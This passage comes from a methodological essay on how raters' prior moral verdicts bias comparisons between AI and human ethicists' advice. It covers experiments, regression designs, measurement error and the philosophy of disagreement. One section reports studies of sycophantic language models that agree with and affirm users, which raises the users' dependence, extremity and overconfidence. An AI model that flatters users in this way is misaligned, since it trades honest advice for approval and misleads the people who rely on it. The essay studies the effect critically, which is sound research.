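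Participants in that study trusted AI less but still tended to move their own judgments towards its advice, especially when the advice was non-utilitarian. Wolff found something similar in a dissertation at the University of Regensburg. People made a moral decision, read advice and then decided again, and they stuck to their first decision much less often when the advice opposed it. Whether the advice came from a human or an AI made little difference.

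Wolff also found that people who rated the advice as more helpful were more likely to change their decision. This complicates the match effect, because some raters who initially disagree with a reply will be persuaded by it and rate it highly. This is another reason to record raters' verdicts before they read the reply.

### How large the match effect might be

Because the experiments used different scales, we compare them by expressing each match effect as a share of its scale's length. The figures for the 1979 experiment and its replication come from the averages described above.

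| Experiment | What people rated | Match effect | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord and colleagues | How well the study was done | 2.5 out of 16 | 15% |
| Lord and colleagues | How convincing it was | 2.7 out of 16 | 17% |
| Guess and Coppock | How well the study was done | 3.0 out of 16 | 19% |
| Guess and Coppock | How convincing it was | 3.2 out of 16 | 20% |
| Bostyn and colleagues | Trust in a partner | 1.0 out of 4 | 25% |
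| Bostyn and colleagues | Credits handed over | 2.1 out of 10 | 21% |

A seven-point scale spans six points, so these shares equal 0.9 to 1.5 points. The invented match effect of 1.2 used earlier falls in the middle of that range. Effects in this range would account for all of GPT-4's blind lead of 0.11 over Appiah if the share of raters who agreed with GPT-4 were 7 to 12 percentage points higher than the share who agreed with him.

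Myers and Everett's results are not in the table because they are reported in standard deviations, but the effect looks similar. A participant who moderately favoured the recommended action would trust the adviser roughly one standard deviation more than one who moderately opposed it.

All of these figures are probably too high for advice columns. Lord and colleagues selected students for their strong views. Bostyn's partners gave only a verdict, so participants had nothing else to judge them by. Appiah's replies are much fuller, and a reader who rejects his conclusion can still enjoy the writing or learn from his reasons. People may also care less about what a stranger should do about a trust fund than about killing a soldier or executing murderers. If the match effect for such letters were only 0.6 points, GPT-4 would need to match about 18 percentage points more raters for agreement to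 explain its lead.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

The best-known evidence that people reward agreement from an AI comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed data used to train an AI. The data consisted of pairs of replies and people's choices of which reply they preferred. The researchers used GPT-4 to label how the replies in each pair differed, including whether one fitted the user's beliefs better, and then estimated how well each difference predicted the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors, although its effect on any single choice was modest.

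The researchers estimated the effect of matching users' beliefs while holding other qualities of the replies constant, which is the reverse of controlling for agreement to measure quality. But a model inferred those beliefs from what users had typed, and many of the conversations had nothing to do with morality. The models and preference data are also from an earlier generation. The result explains why developers might end up with models that agree too readily, but it's weaker evidence about how much a rater's moral verdict affects her opinion of advice.

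Experiments from 2025 are closer to the question. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people consider conflicts with others, including real ones from their own lives. An AI either affirmed what they had done or was more critical. People rated the affirming replies as higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had people discuss political topics with chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbots more and tended to see them as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

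The reaction in that last finding is hard to defend as reasonable, even for someone with a considered view. She might be right to think the chatbot disagreeing with her is mistaken. But a chatbot that argues only for her side is just as one-sided, however confident she is in the conclusion.

These experiments probably overstate how much agreeing with raters' verdicts could help an AI in a blind comparison with an ethicist. A chatbot that affirms someone's behaviour in a quarrel agrees with her verdict and also tells her that she is a good person. Rathje and colleagues found that these two parts have different effects. The one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme, and the validation made the conversation more enjoyable. A rater who reads a reply to someone else's letter may see her own verdict in it, but the praise is for the letter writer.

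## How to measure the prior verdict and partial it out

To separate the quality of an AI's advice from its agreement with raters, a researcher would first record the raters' own verdicts on a set of dilemmas, then have them rate advice written by an AI and by a human. The researcher would compare the ratings while controlling for whether the advice matched each rater's verdict. No published study appears to have done all of this.

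Myers and Everett came close, recording raters' verdicts first and adjusting for agreement, but they put the "human" and "AI" labels on sentences they had written themselves. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, also recorded verdicts first in their second experiment, but GPT-4o wrote all the advice. The table compares these experiments with three in which humans and models each wrote their own texts.

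| Experiment | Recorded verdicts before the advice | Human and AI wrote their own texts | Held verdict match constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meincke and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Aharoni and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Garcia and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Myers and Everett, main studies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Landes and colleagues, second experiment | Yes | No | No |

The last study in the Regensburg dissertation may be closer still. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) recorded people's decisions before they read an AI's or a human's advice, and also asked how helpful the advice was. If the two advisers' texts differed in more than their labels, these data might be enough for an adjusted comparison. But Wolff used the helpfulness ratings to predict who would change their decision, whereas the question here is whether the earlier decision predicts the ratings.

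Aharoni's and Garcia's teams both asked raters whether they agreed with what they had read. Those answers can't replace prior verdicts, because advice changes people's verdicts, sometimes by a lot.

### How far advice moves verdicts

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) presented the footbridge dilemma to an online panel in May 2023 for *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. Each participant first read advice for or against pushing the man, with or without a supporting argument. ChatGPT had written all the advice, but half the participants read that it came from a "moral advisor". The table shows how many of the 1,269 people in the analysis then thought it right to push.

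| Label on the advice | Argument included | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

The argument made no significant difference under either label, but the direction of the advice made a very large one. People were randomly assigned the advice they read, so the groups should have started with about the same mix of verdicts. Even in the row with the smallest difference, then, the answers of roughly 43% of people or more must have depended on which advice they read.

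If a researcher treated these answers as prior verdicts, ChatGPT's argument for pushing would seem to match the verdicts of 70% of its readers, and its argument against pushing would seem to match those of 73%. These shares add up to 143% after reading the advice, but they must have added up to 100% before, because nobody can hold both verdicts.

The footbridge dilemma is an extreme case. Krügel and colleagues chose it because, in an earlier experiment, advice had influenced people's judgments of it surprisingly strongly. They used answers that ChatGPT gave in December 2022 and note that it no longer takes a side on this dilemma.

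Landes and colleagues used problems closer to those in an advice column. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds an online buyer offering $300. For each of six dilemmas, GPT-4o wrote four sentences defending the selfish option and four defending the generous one. In the first experiment, 189 people in the United Kingdom read one kind of advice, attributed either to GPT-4o or to "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". Those who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale. The label had no significant effect.

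These participants also rated the advice. The generous advice averaged 78.9 out of 100 and the selfish advice 39.2, a gap of about 40 points between advice from the same model on the same dilemmas. As a share of the scale, that is about twice the effect in the previous section's experiments on agreement, but it isn't a pure match effect. GPT-4o may have argued less well for selfishness ("your uncle will likely understand your decision as a smart financial move"), and people may look down on selfish advice even when it tempts them. Landes and colleagues did not record prior verdicts in this experiment, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

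In the second experiment, 490 new participants first gave a verdict on either the laptop dilemma or a used-car dilemma, mixed in with five other questions. They then tried a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to give either useful or useless advice. Afterward, they saw their original dilemma again, with some of the advice from the first experiment, and gave a second verdict.

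Participants' answers moved by an average of 18.5 points out of 100. Among people who had used the helpful AdviceAI, generous advice moved answers about 6 points towards generosity, and selfish advice moved them about 18 points the other way. People who had seen AdviceAI give useless advice thought much less of it, but the shifts in their answers were not significantly different.

*Robots in the moral loop* found a similar shift among military cadets. After an adviser recommended minimising total deaths, the cadets' median judgment moved from 2 to 3 on a five-point scale. Robot and human advisers had about the same effect.

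People seem to change their verdicts even when advice gives no reasons, so their stated agreement may not tell us about the quality of the reasoning. In their third experiment, Landes and colleagues gave 663 people the selfish recommendation with good reasons, with no reasons, or with absurd ones, including a prediction by "mythical fortune-telling squirrels". The version without reasons restated the dilemma to make up the length. Good reasons and no reasons moved people about equally, from an average of 25 points on the generous side of the scale to 17. The absurd reasons backfired and made answers about 7 points more generous.

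Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as nothing in it looks obviously wrong. If so, some raters who say they agree with GPT-4 are just deferring to it. Raters in a blind comparison might defer less, because they do not know who is advising them, but Krügel's unnamed "moral advisor" was very persuasive without giving reasons.

The ratings in the third experiment followed a different pattern from the verdicts. Participants rated AdviceAI's quality highest when it gave good reasons, lower when it gave none, and lowest when the reasons were absurd. All three groups read the same recommendation and were assigned at random, so the share who already agreed with it should have been about the same in each. The differences in ratings must therefore come from the rest of the text. This is some of the clearest evidence that raters respond to more than the verdict,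 although the published test covers all three versions together, and the absurd reasons may account for most of the difference.

### Why adjusting for stated agreement misleads

A rater's stated agreement depends on both her prior verdict and how the advice affected her. Controlling for it removes both influences, though the researcher wanted to remove only that of the prior verdict.

In an invented case, 100 raters read an AI's advice and another 100 read an ethicist's. Each adviser's verdict matches the prior verdict of 50 of the 100 raters who read it. The AI then persuades 20 of the 50 who disagreed, while the ethicist persuades only 5, so 70% of raters now agree with the AI and 55% with the ethicist. If raters who agree give 5.6 points and the rest give 4.4, the AI's average rating is 0.18 points higher.

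These are the same numbers as in the first section's example, where the AI led only because it matched more raters' verdicts. Adjusting for stated agreement makes the lead disappear in both cases. But here both advisers started with the same number of supporters, and the AI led because it was more persuasive. Adjusting for the prior verdict would correctly keep the 0.18-point lead.

The adjustment can even make the better-rated adviser look worse. Suppose that raters who have just changed their minds give 5.0 points, while those who agreed all along give 5.6. The AI then averages 5.12 overall and the ethicist 5.03. But among raters who end up agreeing, the AI averages only 5.43 and the ethicist 5.55, because more of those who agree with the AI have just changed their minds. Raters who still disagree give both advisers 4.4. With stated agreement held constant, the AI therefore looks worse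 than the ethicist only because it persuaded more raters.

Statisticians call this post-treatment bias, and it can arise without any regression. Krügel and colleagues asked people to rate the advice's plausibility from 0 to 6 and compared the ratings of those who had followed it. When the advice included an argument, followers rated it 4.31 on average if they thought it came from ChatGPT and 3.79 if they thought it came from a moral advisor, although the text was identical. The researchers suggest that people rationalise their judgments after making them. But the advice also affected who was in each group of followers. Fewer people followed ChatGPT, so a larger share of those who did may have already held the same view. This probably explains only a small part of the half-point difference, because the two labels had similar numbers of followers, but we can't check without knowing people's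 prior verdicts.

Excluding participants can cause the same problem. Krügel and colleagues kept only people who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), the experiment they were building on, this rule left 767 of 1,851 people. If people remember advice better when they have followed it, the rule will make advice look more influential than it is. A rating experiment should test attention before raters read the advice.

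### What the adjustment would do to Aharoni's results

Stated agreement is a poor control, but it is the only one available for the comparison between GPT-4 and the students, and we can estimate the effect of adjusting for it. We calculated the adjusted figures below from published averages. Aharoni and colleagues did not report them.

For each quality, imagine a line that predicts a rater's score from how much more often she agreed with GPT-4 than with the students. Where that difference is zero, the line gives the expected score for a rater who agreed with both equally often. This is the adjusted mean:

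adjusted mean = *M*q − *r* × (*SD*q / *SD*a) × *M*a

*M*q and *SD*q are the mean and standard deviation for the quality, *M*a and *SD*a are those for agreement, and *r* is the correlation between the two. The article does not appear to give these correlations in its main text, but it gives a Cronbach's alpha of 0.824 for the ten questions. The average correlation between two questions is therefore roughly 0.824 / (10 − 9 × 0.824) ≈ 0.32.

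The adjustment for trustworthiness is 0.32 × (2.29 / 2.83) × 2.10, or 0.54 points, which moves the mean from −1.54 to −1.00. Negative scores favour GPT-4. The last column shows the correlation at which GPT-4's lead would disappear.

| Quality | Reported mean | Mean adjusted for stated agreement | Correlation that would remove the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | −2.96 | −2.34 | 1.52 (impossible) |
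| Rational | −2.40 | −1.74 | 1.16 (impossible) |
| Trustworthy | −1.54 | −1.00 | 0.91 |
| Virtuous | −1.17 | −0.61 | 0.67 |
| Fair | −1.12 | −0.53 | 0.60 |
| Better person | −1.08 | −0.51 | 0.61 |
| Compassionate | 0.01 | 0.69 | No lead to remove |

This adjustment could not remove GPT-4's lead on intelligence or rationality, even if those ratings correlated perfectly with agreement. Its lead on trustworthiness would probably remain too. The leads on virtue, fairness and being a better person are more doubtful, because correlations of 0.6 or 0.7 between two such questions are quite possible.

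The 0.32 figure is also probably too low for most of these qualities. It is an average over all the questions, including those about bias and emotion, on which raters saw little difference between GPT-4 and the students. Agreement may correlate much more strongly with trustworthiness than with bias or emotion. At a correlation of 0.6, the adjusted means would be −1.79 for intelligence, −0.52 for trustworthiness and only −0.12 for virtue. Anyone with the raw data could replace our guess with the real correlations.

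But even the real correlations would only allow an adjustment for stated agreement, which raters reported after reading both passages, in the same block as the quality questions. If a better explanation persuaded a rater to agree, the adjustment would remove some of the quality it was meant to isolate.

The adjusted means could be too close to zero because agreement partly reflects good reasoning, or too far from zero because 0.32 is too low. So they don't set an upper or lower limit on what would remain after adjusting for prior verdicts.

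### Recording the verdict and coding the advice

A better experiment would first show raters each letter without advice and ask what the writer should do. Landes and colleagues used a slider from one option to the other, which records which option a rater favors and by how much. A separate question about confidence is still useful, because someone who puts the slider in the middle may have thought hard and found the case balanced, or may not have thought about it at all, and the second person is probably much easier to persuade.

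Many letters have more than two possible answers. The man with the hidden trust fund could tell his spouse everything, admit to the money but not the amount, give it away, or keep quiet. The researchers should ask a small group of people to answer in their own words and use those answers to make the list of options. If they based the list on the advice, it would leave out any option that neither adviser had considered, and some raters would have to choose a verdict they don't hold.

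Next, coders read each piece of advice and decide which option it recommends. They should not know who wrote it or how raters scored it, since a coder who expects chatbots to be evasive may read evasion into an AI's text. Two people should code every text independently, and a third should settle disagreements. For the 20 letters that Meincke and colleagues used, each coder would read 40 replies, which would take an afternoon.

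The coders also need a category for advice that recommends nothing. Counting such advice as half a match would assume that raters score it exactly halfway between advice that agrees with their verdict and advice that disagrees. The experiment should test that assumption.

### The regression

With verdicts and codes in hand, the researcher can fit a mixed model, a regression that allows for some raters being more generous than others and some dilemmas being easier to advise on. Leaving out the noncommittal texts for the moment, it is

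rating = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × AI + *b*₂ × match + *b*₃ × AI × match + rater effect + dilemma effect + error

Here AI is 1 for the AI's advice and 0 for the ethicist's, and match is 1 if the advice recommends what the rater had already said and 0 if it recommends something else. The table gives each coefficient's meaning and its value in an invented example from the first section, in which the ethicist's advice scores 5.6 with raters it matches and 4.4 with the rest, and the AI's scores 5.6 and 4.8.

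| Coefficient | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *b*₀ | Average rating of the ethicist's advice among raters it contradicts | 4.4 |
| *b*₁ | How much higher the AI scores among raters it contradicts | 0.4 |
| *b*₂ | The ethicist's match effect | 1.2 |
| *b*₃ | How much larger the AI's match effect is than the ethicist's | −0.4 |

The coefficient *b*₁ is the AI's lead only among raters whose verdict the advice contradicts, 0.4 points, so it should not be reported as the overall lead after adjustment. Among raters whose verdict the advice matches, the lead is *b*₁ + *b*₃, which is zero. If both advisers matched the same share *s* of raters, the AI would lead by *b*₁ + *b*₃ × *s* overall. This is 0.18 points at the ethicist's match rate and 0.12 at the AI's, the two answers given in the first section. A researcher should choose one of these rates in advance, preferably in a preregistration,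 and report the lead at the other as well.

If raters answer on a slider, match can run from −1 (completely opposed to the advice) to 1 (completely in favour) instead of being coded 0 or 1. Then *b*₁ is the AI's lead among raters who lean neither way, which is close to what most people would mean by an adjusted lead. However, this coding assumes that ratings rise linearly with agreement, and they may not.

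Noncommittal advice needs its own term, which estimates how much higher a reply without a verdict scores than one that contradicts the rater. This would settle a question from the discussion of the advice columns, whether readers find vague advice irritating or read their own opinion into it. The estimate will be unreliable if only one adviser ever hedges. If GPT-4 gave no verdict on eight letters and Appiah on none, the model could not separate the effect of hedging from the effect of GPT-4's style when it hedges.

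The model should also let the AI's lead vary from letter to letter, since Meincke and colleagues found that it varied a great deal. Otherwise the model treats hundreds of ratings of the same 20 pairs of replies as independent evidence about AIs and ethicists, and its confidence intervals come out too narrow. Recruiting more raters does not make up for having too few letters.

Detecting a small lead would take a large experiment even before any adjustment. In the main study by Meincke and colleagues, GPT-4's blind lead of 0.11 had a *p* of .082, which implies a standard error of about 0.063. An 80% chance of finding a true lead of that size significant would require a standard error of about 0.039. That would take roughly 2.6 times as much data, with more letters as well as more raters.

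Finally, the adjusted lead still includes the effect of style, which could account for most of it if *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* is right. The researcher could also control for the length of each reply, but longer replies also contain more reasons.

### Mistakes in recording the match

A regression can only remove the influence of what the researchers measured, and they will measure imperfectly whether advice matches a rater's verdict. Some raters click on the wrong option or haven't made up their minds, and coders sometimes misread advice. In the study discussed in the first section, GPT-4o's coding of advice differed from a human coder's 12% of the time.

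Even random mistakes in the control variable make the regression underestimate the match effect and the difference in match rates, so it subtracts too little. In the example where the AI's lead of 0.18 comes entirely from matching, the adjusted lead should be zero. If the researchers record one match in ten wrongly, at random, it is about 0.07. If they get one in five wrong, it is about 0.12, so two-thirds of the lead remains even though none of it reflects quality.

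Jacob Westfall and Tal Yarkoni showed in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (2016) how often this leads psychologists to false conclusions. A larger sample makes the problem worse, because the leftover 0.07 points don't shrink as more raters take part, but their standard error does. Researchers who ran a big enough experiment would almost certainly report that the AI beats the ethicist "controlling for verdict match", even though the two are equally good.

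Researchers could measure these mistakes by asking some raters for their verdicts twice, a week apart and with no advice in between, and counting how many change. The 18.5-point shift that Landes and colleagues found doesn't measure this error rate, since everyone in that experiment read advice before answering again, and some of the shift may come from people failing to return the slider to its earlier position. With an estimate of the error rate, researchers can correct the model, or at least show how inaccurate the recorded verdicts would have to be for the AI's remaining lead to disappear.

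Matches also aren't random, even if researchers record them perfectly. People who think the trust-fund husband should confess may differ in other ways from people who think he shouldn't. If those who favor confession also rate everything more generously, advice to confess will seem to benefit from matching. The rater effect corrects for this if each rater judges many letters. It helps if the advisers disagree on some letters, because the same generous raters then agree with one reply and disagree with the other.

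### Whether asking first changes the ratings

A rater who has just told a researcher that the husband should confess may feel obliged to defend that answer, and mark down a conflicting reply more harshly than if she hadn't been asked. The experiment would then overestimate the match effect. She may also guess what the experiment is about.

Existing results suggest that people can still change their verdicts after being asked for them first. In Wolff's last study, people gave up their first decisions much more often when the advice opposed them. The advice also moved answers more in Landes's second experiment, where participants had already given a verdict, than in the first, where they had not, but the comparison isn't fair because the second experiment used only dilemmas on which the advice had worked well in the first. People who change their verdict may also still resent the advice that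 changed it. Neither experiment had a group that rated the same advice without giving a verdict first, so nobody has directly measured how asking first affects ratings.

An experimenter could easily test whether asking for verdicts beforehand affects the ratings by asking only a random half of the raters. If the AI's unadjusted lead is about the same in both halves, asking has probably done little harm. If it differs, the researcher at least knows how much of the result depends on the procedure. It would also help to ask several days earlier and to include extra dilemmas that never come up again, as Landes and colleagues did.

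Researchers can avoid the problem entirely by having one group give verdicts on all the letters without seeing any advice, and another rate the advice without being asked for a verdict. If both groups come from the same population, the first group's verdicts show how often each adviser agrees with people like the raters. The researchers can then check whether the AI's lead in ratings is larger on letters where its advantage in agreement is larger. But this compares letters, not raters, so 20 letters provide only 20 data points. Appiah may also write less well on letters where he takes an unpopular position, and with this method researchers could not tell whether his ratings fell because of the writing or the position.

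### Having each adviser argue both sides

The strongest design equalizes match rates from the start, so no regression is needed to adjust for them. For each dilemma, the ethicist writes one reply for each side, for example one recommending that a husband confess and another recommending that he keep quiet, and the AI does the same. Each rater then sees replies chosen at random from the four. Whatever raters believed beforehand, the two advisers' replies will match their verdicts equally often, apart from chance. Comparing the average ratings then shows which adviser raters prefer.

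Mistakes in recording prior verdicts no longer affect this comparison, because the match rate doesn't differ between the advisers. The researchers could even skip asking for the verdicts. But it would be better to ask at least some raters, because their answers also make it possible to estimate the match effect. This design gives the best possible estimate of that effect, since whether a rater reads a reply that agrees with her depends on chance rather than on her character.

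Landes and colleagues have already run half of this experiment. They had GPT-4o argue both sides of six dilemmas, and in their second experiment they knew participants' views beforehand and randomly chose which side the advice took. Their published data include participants' ratings of AdviceAI's quality, so someone could compare ratings from people whose verdict the advice matched with ratings from people whose verdict it contradicted. This would show how much a match affects ratings of AI-written advice on everyday dilemmas, although the comparison would cover only two dilemmas and include no human adviser.

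Wolff's third study varied the source and the verdict together. Participants saw advice from an AI and a human side by side, and in some versions the two gave opposite recommendations. Participants followed the AI and the human about equally often. They were much more likely to follow the adviser they rated more helpful, but Wolff warns that they may have called it helpful because it recommended what they already preferred. Recording their preferences first would have shown whether they did.

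The design still lacks a human ethicist willing to argue against his own convictions. His reply for the side he rejects may be worse than anything he would publish. A language model can probably argue for either side on request more easily, so the design might favour the AI for a skill that has little to do with good advice. Raters could compare only the replies in which the advisers defend verdicts they would have chosen themselves, but then the two advisers would no longer match raters' own verdicts equally often.

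The design also leaves out the choice of verdict, which is a large part of an ethicist's job. People write to The Ethicist to find out what they should do, and an excellent argument for an assigned option wouldn't satisfy them. One solution is to also include a reply from each adviser in which the adviser chooses the verdict. If the AI led among these free replies but not among the assigned ones, its choice of verdicts would be the likely explanation, either because they matched more raters' own verdicts or because raters admired them for other reasons. The raters' prior verdicts would help to separate these two explanations.

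Some letters have only one defensible answer. No ethicist could write a serious reply telling a reader to keep a wallet she saw a neighbour drop, and a model that did would only get bad ratings. The researchers would have to drop these letters, but they would lose little, because two sensible advisers would give the same verdict on them anyway.

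## Whether agreement should be removed at all

The methods in the previous section remove the effect of agreement between the adviser's verdict and the rater's. That can be a mistake, as the letter about the wallet shows. Nearly all raters would tell the letter writer to return a wallet she saw her neighbour drop, and they would be right. An adviser who told her to keep it would deserve his low ratings, and controlling for agreement would hide the main fault in his advice.

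### When a match is evidence of good advice

Suppose that 100 yes-or-no letters each have a right answer. The AI answers 90 correctly and the ethicist 70, and they write equally well. Raters' prior verdicts are right 80% of the time, and everyone's mistakes are unrelated. A rater matches the AI when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. By the same calculation, she matches the ethicist 62% of the time. If a match adds 1.2 points, as in the earlier examples, the AI leads by 0.14 points. Once we hold the match constant, the lead is zero, so the advisers look equally good even though the ethicist is wrong three times as often.

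If the AI is right on a share *x* of letters, the ethicist on a share *y* and raters on a share *c*, then

AI match rate − ethicist match rate = (*x* − *y*)(2*c* − 1)

The table keeps both advisers the same and changes only how often raters are right.

| Raters right | AI match rate | Ethicist match rate | AI's lead | AI's lead after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 62% | +0.14 | 0 |
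| 60% | 58% | 54% | +0.05 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 42% | 46% | −0.05 | 0 |

The unadjusted lead favours the better adviser only if raters are right more than half the time. The Condorcet jury theorem has the same condition, as Schuster and Kilov (2025) discuss in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*. Machine learning researchers have used the theorem to explain how an AI can learn to outperform the crowd that trained it. If voters judge independently and are each right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than any one voter. With 101 independent voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

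But raters need to be right about the letters on which the advisers disagree, not just about most letters. Suppose both advisers give the right answer on 80 easy letters, where 90% of raters agree with them. On the other 20, 70% of raters are wrong, and the AI gives the majority's answer while the ethicist gives the right one. Raters are right 78% of the time overall, but they agree with the AI 86% of the time and with the ethicist only 78%. The AI therefore leads by about 0.10 points, although the ethicist is right about every letter and the AI is wrong about a fifth of them.

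Adjusting for agreement would improve the comparison by removing that misleading lead, but it would not show that the ethicist is better. The adjusted comparison still would not account for whether either adviser's verdicts are right.

### When a match shows only that advice is popular

Schuster and Kilov doubt that anyone can establish how reliable crowds are on controversial moral questions. Moral disagreements have no test comparable to a biopsy, which can settle a disagreement between dermatologists about a mole, or to photographs of people whose identity is already known, which engineers can use to test a face-recognition system. The crowd's mistakes may also be systematic. In a society that glorifies youth, most people might wrongly think it right to endanger the old to protect the young, and asking more of them would not correct the mistake.

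Schuster and Kilov discuss using crowds' judgments to train AI systems, but their argument applies equally to using crowds to grade advice. If we can't check whether raters are right about a letter, a match with their verdicts shows only that the advice is popular.

There is also a reason to want advice that doesn't match. If a reader already holds the verdict that an adviser recommends, the advice won't change her mind about what to do. It can correct her only if she is wrong and the adviser is right, and it can mislead her only if she is right and he is wrong. Suppose that a share *t* of readers whom the advice contradicts adopt its verdict. The share of readers who are right then changes by

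*t* × [(1 − *c*)*x* − *c*(1 − *x*)] = *t*(*x* − *c*)

In the first example, if 30% of contradicted readers switch to the adviser's verdict, the AI raises the share of readers who are right from 80% to 83%, while the ethicist lowers it to 77%. Advice improves readers' verdicts only if it is right more often than they are, and all of the improvement happens among the readers it contradicts, who are also the most likely to rate it lower.

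This somewhat understates the value of a match. The man with the hidden trust fund already leans towards telling his spouse, and a reply that agrees with him might give him the courage to do it, or better words for it. Still, people can get agreement from most of their friends. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* argues that people seeking moral advice sometimes need a challenge more than an expert's answer, and don't always recognise good advice.

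### Marcus's objection to crowd ratings

Gary Marcus made a related objection when Scientific American asked him about the comparisons with Appiah. He said that ethical dilemmas typically have no straightforward right answer, and that someone who reads a reply quickly might struggle to accept a conclusion Appiah reached after long thought. He called it "wrongheaded" to assume that the average judgment of crowd workers is more reliable than Appiah's.

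The response times in the pilot study suggest that he is right about the speed. Terwiesch and Meincke report that the median Prolific participant who compared pairs of replies took 29 minutes for ten letters and a short survey, or less than three minutes per letter. The letter about the trust fund is about 175 words long, and the two replies to a letter average 666 words together. Reading all of that once takes three and a half minutes at a normal speed of about 240 words a minute. The median expert took 39 minutes, which leaves little time for thought after the reading. Meincke and colleagues discarded answers that arrived within 20 seconds, which made up about 15% of the MBA students' choices.

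Nobody seems to have replied to Marcus directly, but Terwiesch and Meincke had already defended lay ratings in 2023. They start from a premise much like his, that most ethical dilemmas have no single best solution, but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that we should therefore judge an adviser by how useful the advice seems to the person facing the dilemma. Ideally, the letter writers would have rated the advice themselves, but they were anonymous, so other raters had to imagine being in their place.

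This is a good defence of measuring usefulness, but a less convincing defence of the claim that the AI's moral advice is as good as Appiah's. A reader can find a reply useful even if it leaves out someone she is about to hurt, and a dilemma without a single best answer can still have plenty of bad ones. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that the pilot showed "a tie in the ability", but it measured how useful people found the advice. Terwiesch seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. He told Penn Today that he has stopped reading Appiah's column because knowing that he might as well ask ChatGPT has taken the fun out of it.

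Meincke and colleagues concede that lay raters might miss nuances or subtle flaws in a model's reasoning, so they also recruited MBA students and experts. The experts didn't prefer Appiah either, although there were too few to settle much. This partly answers Marcus, who complained about casual crowd workers. But more qualified raters still have prior verdicts, so recruiting experts doesn't remove the effect of matching.

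One could also deny that Appiah's judgment deserves more weight than anyone else's. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) quotes Patrick Hurley, who holds that practically no one is an authority on morality because moral questions are so hotly contested. Schuster and Kilov cite Peter Singer's opposing argument that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has ample time to think, should reach sound conclusions more often than someone with neither advantage. They add that philosophers also disagree widely, so it would be hard to tell which of them are the experts.

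The part of Singer's argument about time seems right to me, and it supports Marcus without requiring that moral philosophers have special insight. But even if Hurley is right, Appiah's lack of authority doesn't make the raters authorities. Hurley's view leaves us with no reliable judge of the verdicts, which is a reason to keep raters' agreement with them out of the comparison.

### What a rater should make of dissent

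Philosophers have written a lot about what to do when someone you respect disagrees with you. They mostly discuss how confident you should remain, not what marks to give, but their answers help show when it is unreasonable for a rater to mark advice down for contradicting her.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) defends the *equal weight view*. Suppose that you and a friend watch a horse race and name different winners. Before the race, you thought that if you disagreed, you would each be equally likely to be right. Elga says that you should still think so afterwards, even if it seemed to you that your horse clearly won. Otherwise, you could watch many races, assume each time that your friend had probably made the mistake, and become convinced that you were the better judge, with no evidence except that she disagreed with you.

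More generally, Elga says you should set aside your own reasoning about the disputed question and ask who you would have expected to be right if the two of you disagreed. You can still consider the circumstances, such as whether one of you was tired. If you trust the other person's judgment more than your own, you should think she is probably right.

A rater who follows Elga can still give matching advice higher marks for correctness. Suppose she expects both herself and the unnamed writer to be right about 80% of letters, and thinks their mistakes are independent. When they agree, the chance that both are right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. When they disagree, the chance that the writer is right is 50%, or 69% if she expects him to be right about 90% of letters. She can therefore trust a dissenting reply less than a matching one, but she should not assume that it is probably wrong. She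 also should not disagree with a writer on ten letters, mark him down each time, and conclude that he is a worse judge than her.

Elga allows exceptions. If you work out that your share of a dinner bill is $28 and your friend says $280, you can conclude that she is probably wrong, because even before doing the sum you would have expected an absurd answer to be a mistake. A rater can likewise conclude that advice to keep the neighbour's wallet is probably wrong.

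People who disagree about one moral question also tend to disagree about related ones. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and the treatment of terminally ill infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion and needn't give her view equal weight. If they disagree about nearly everything in ethics, Ann may have no neutral way to judge how reliable Beth is on moral questions.

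A rater who rejects Appiah's whole moral outlook could use this to justify low marks, but it would be a weak justification for most of the letters in the pilot. A dispute about who should get two Taylor Swift tickets, for example, is much easier to separate from the rest of someone's morality than a dispute about abortion.

Kelly (2005), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, argues against the equal weight view. When two equally capable people study the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, he thinks what each should believe depends mainly on what the evidence supports. The one who weighed it correctly may stay confident, and the other should change her mind, even though both feel equally sure. If so, two raters could give a dissenting reply the same low mark for the same stated reason, and only one of them would be reasonable. A researcher couldn't tell from their ratings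 which one that was, so no regression could remove only the unreasonable part of the match effect.

Kelly defends standing by one's own verdict, but only for someone who has thoroughly scrutinised the evidence. If one person has studied it carefully and another has only glanced at it, he says the hasty one should give considerable weight to the careful one's judgment. A rater who has spent three minutes with a letter is therefore in a weak position to dismiss a columnist who has thought about it at length. On this point, Kelly supports Marcus as much as Elga does.

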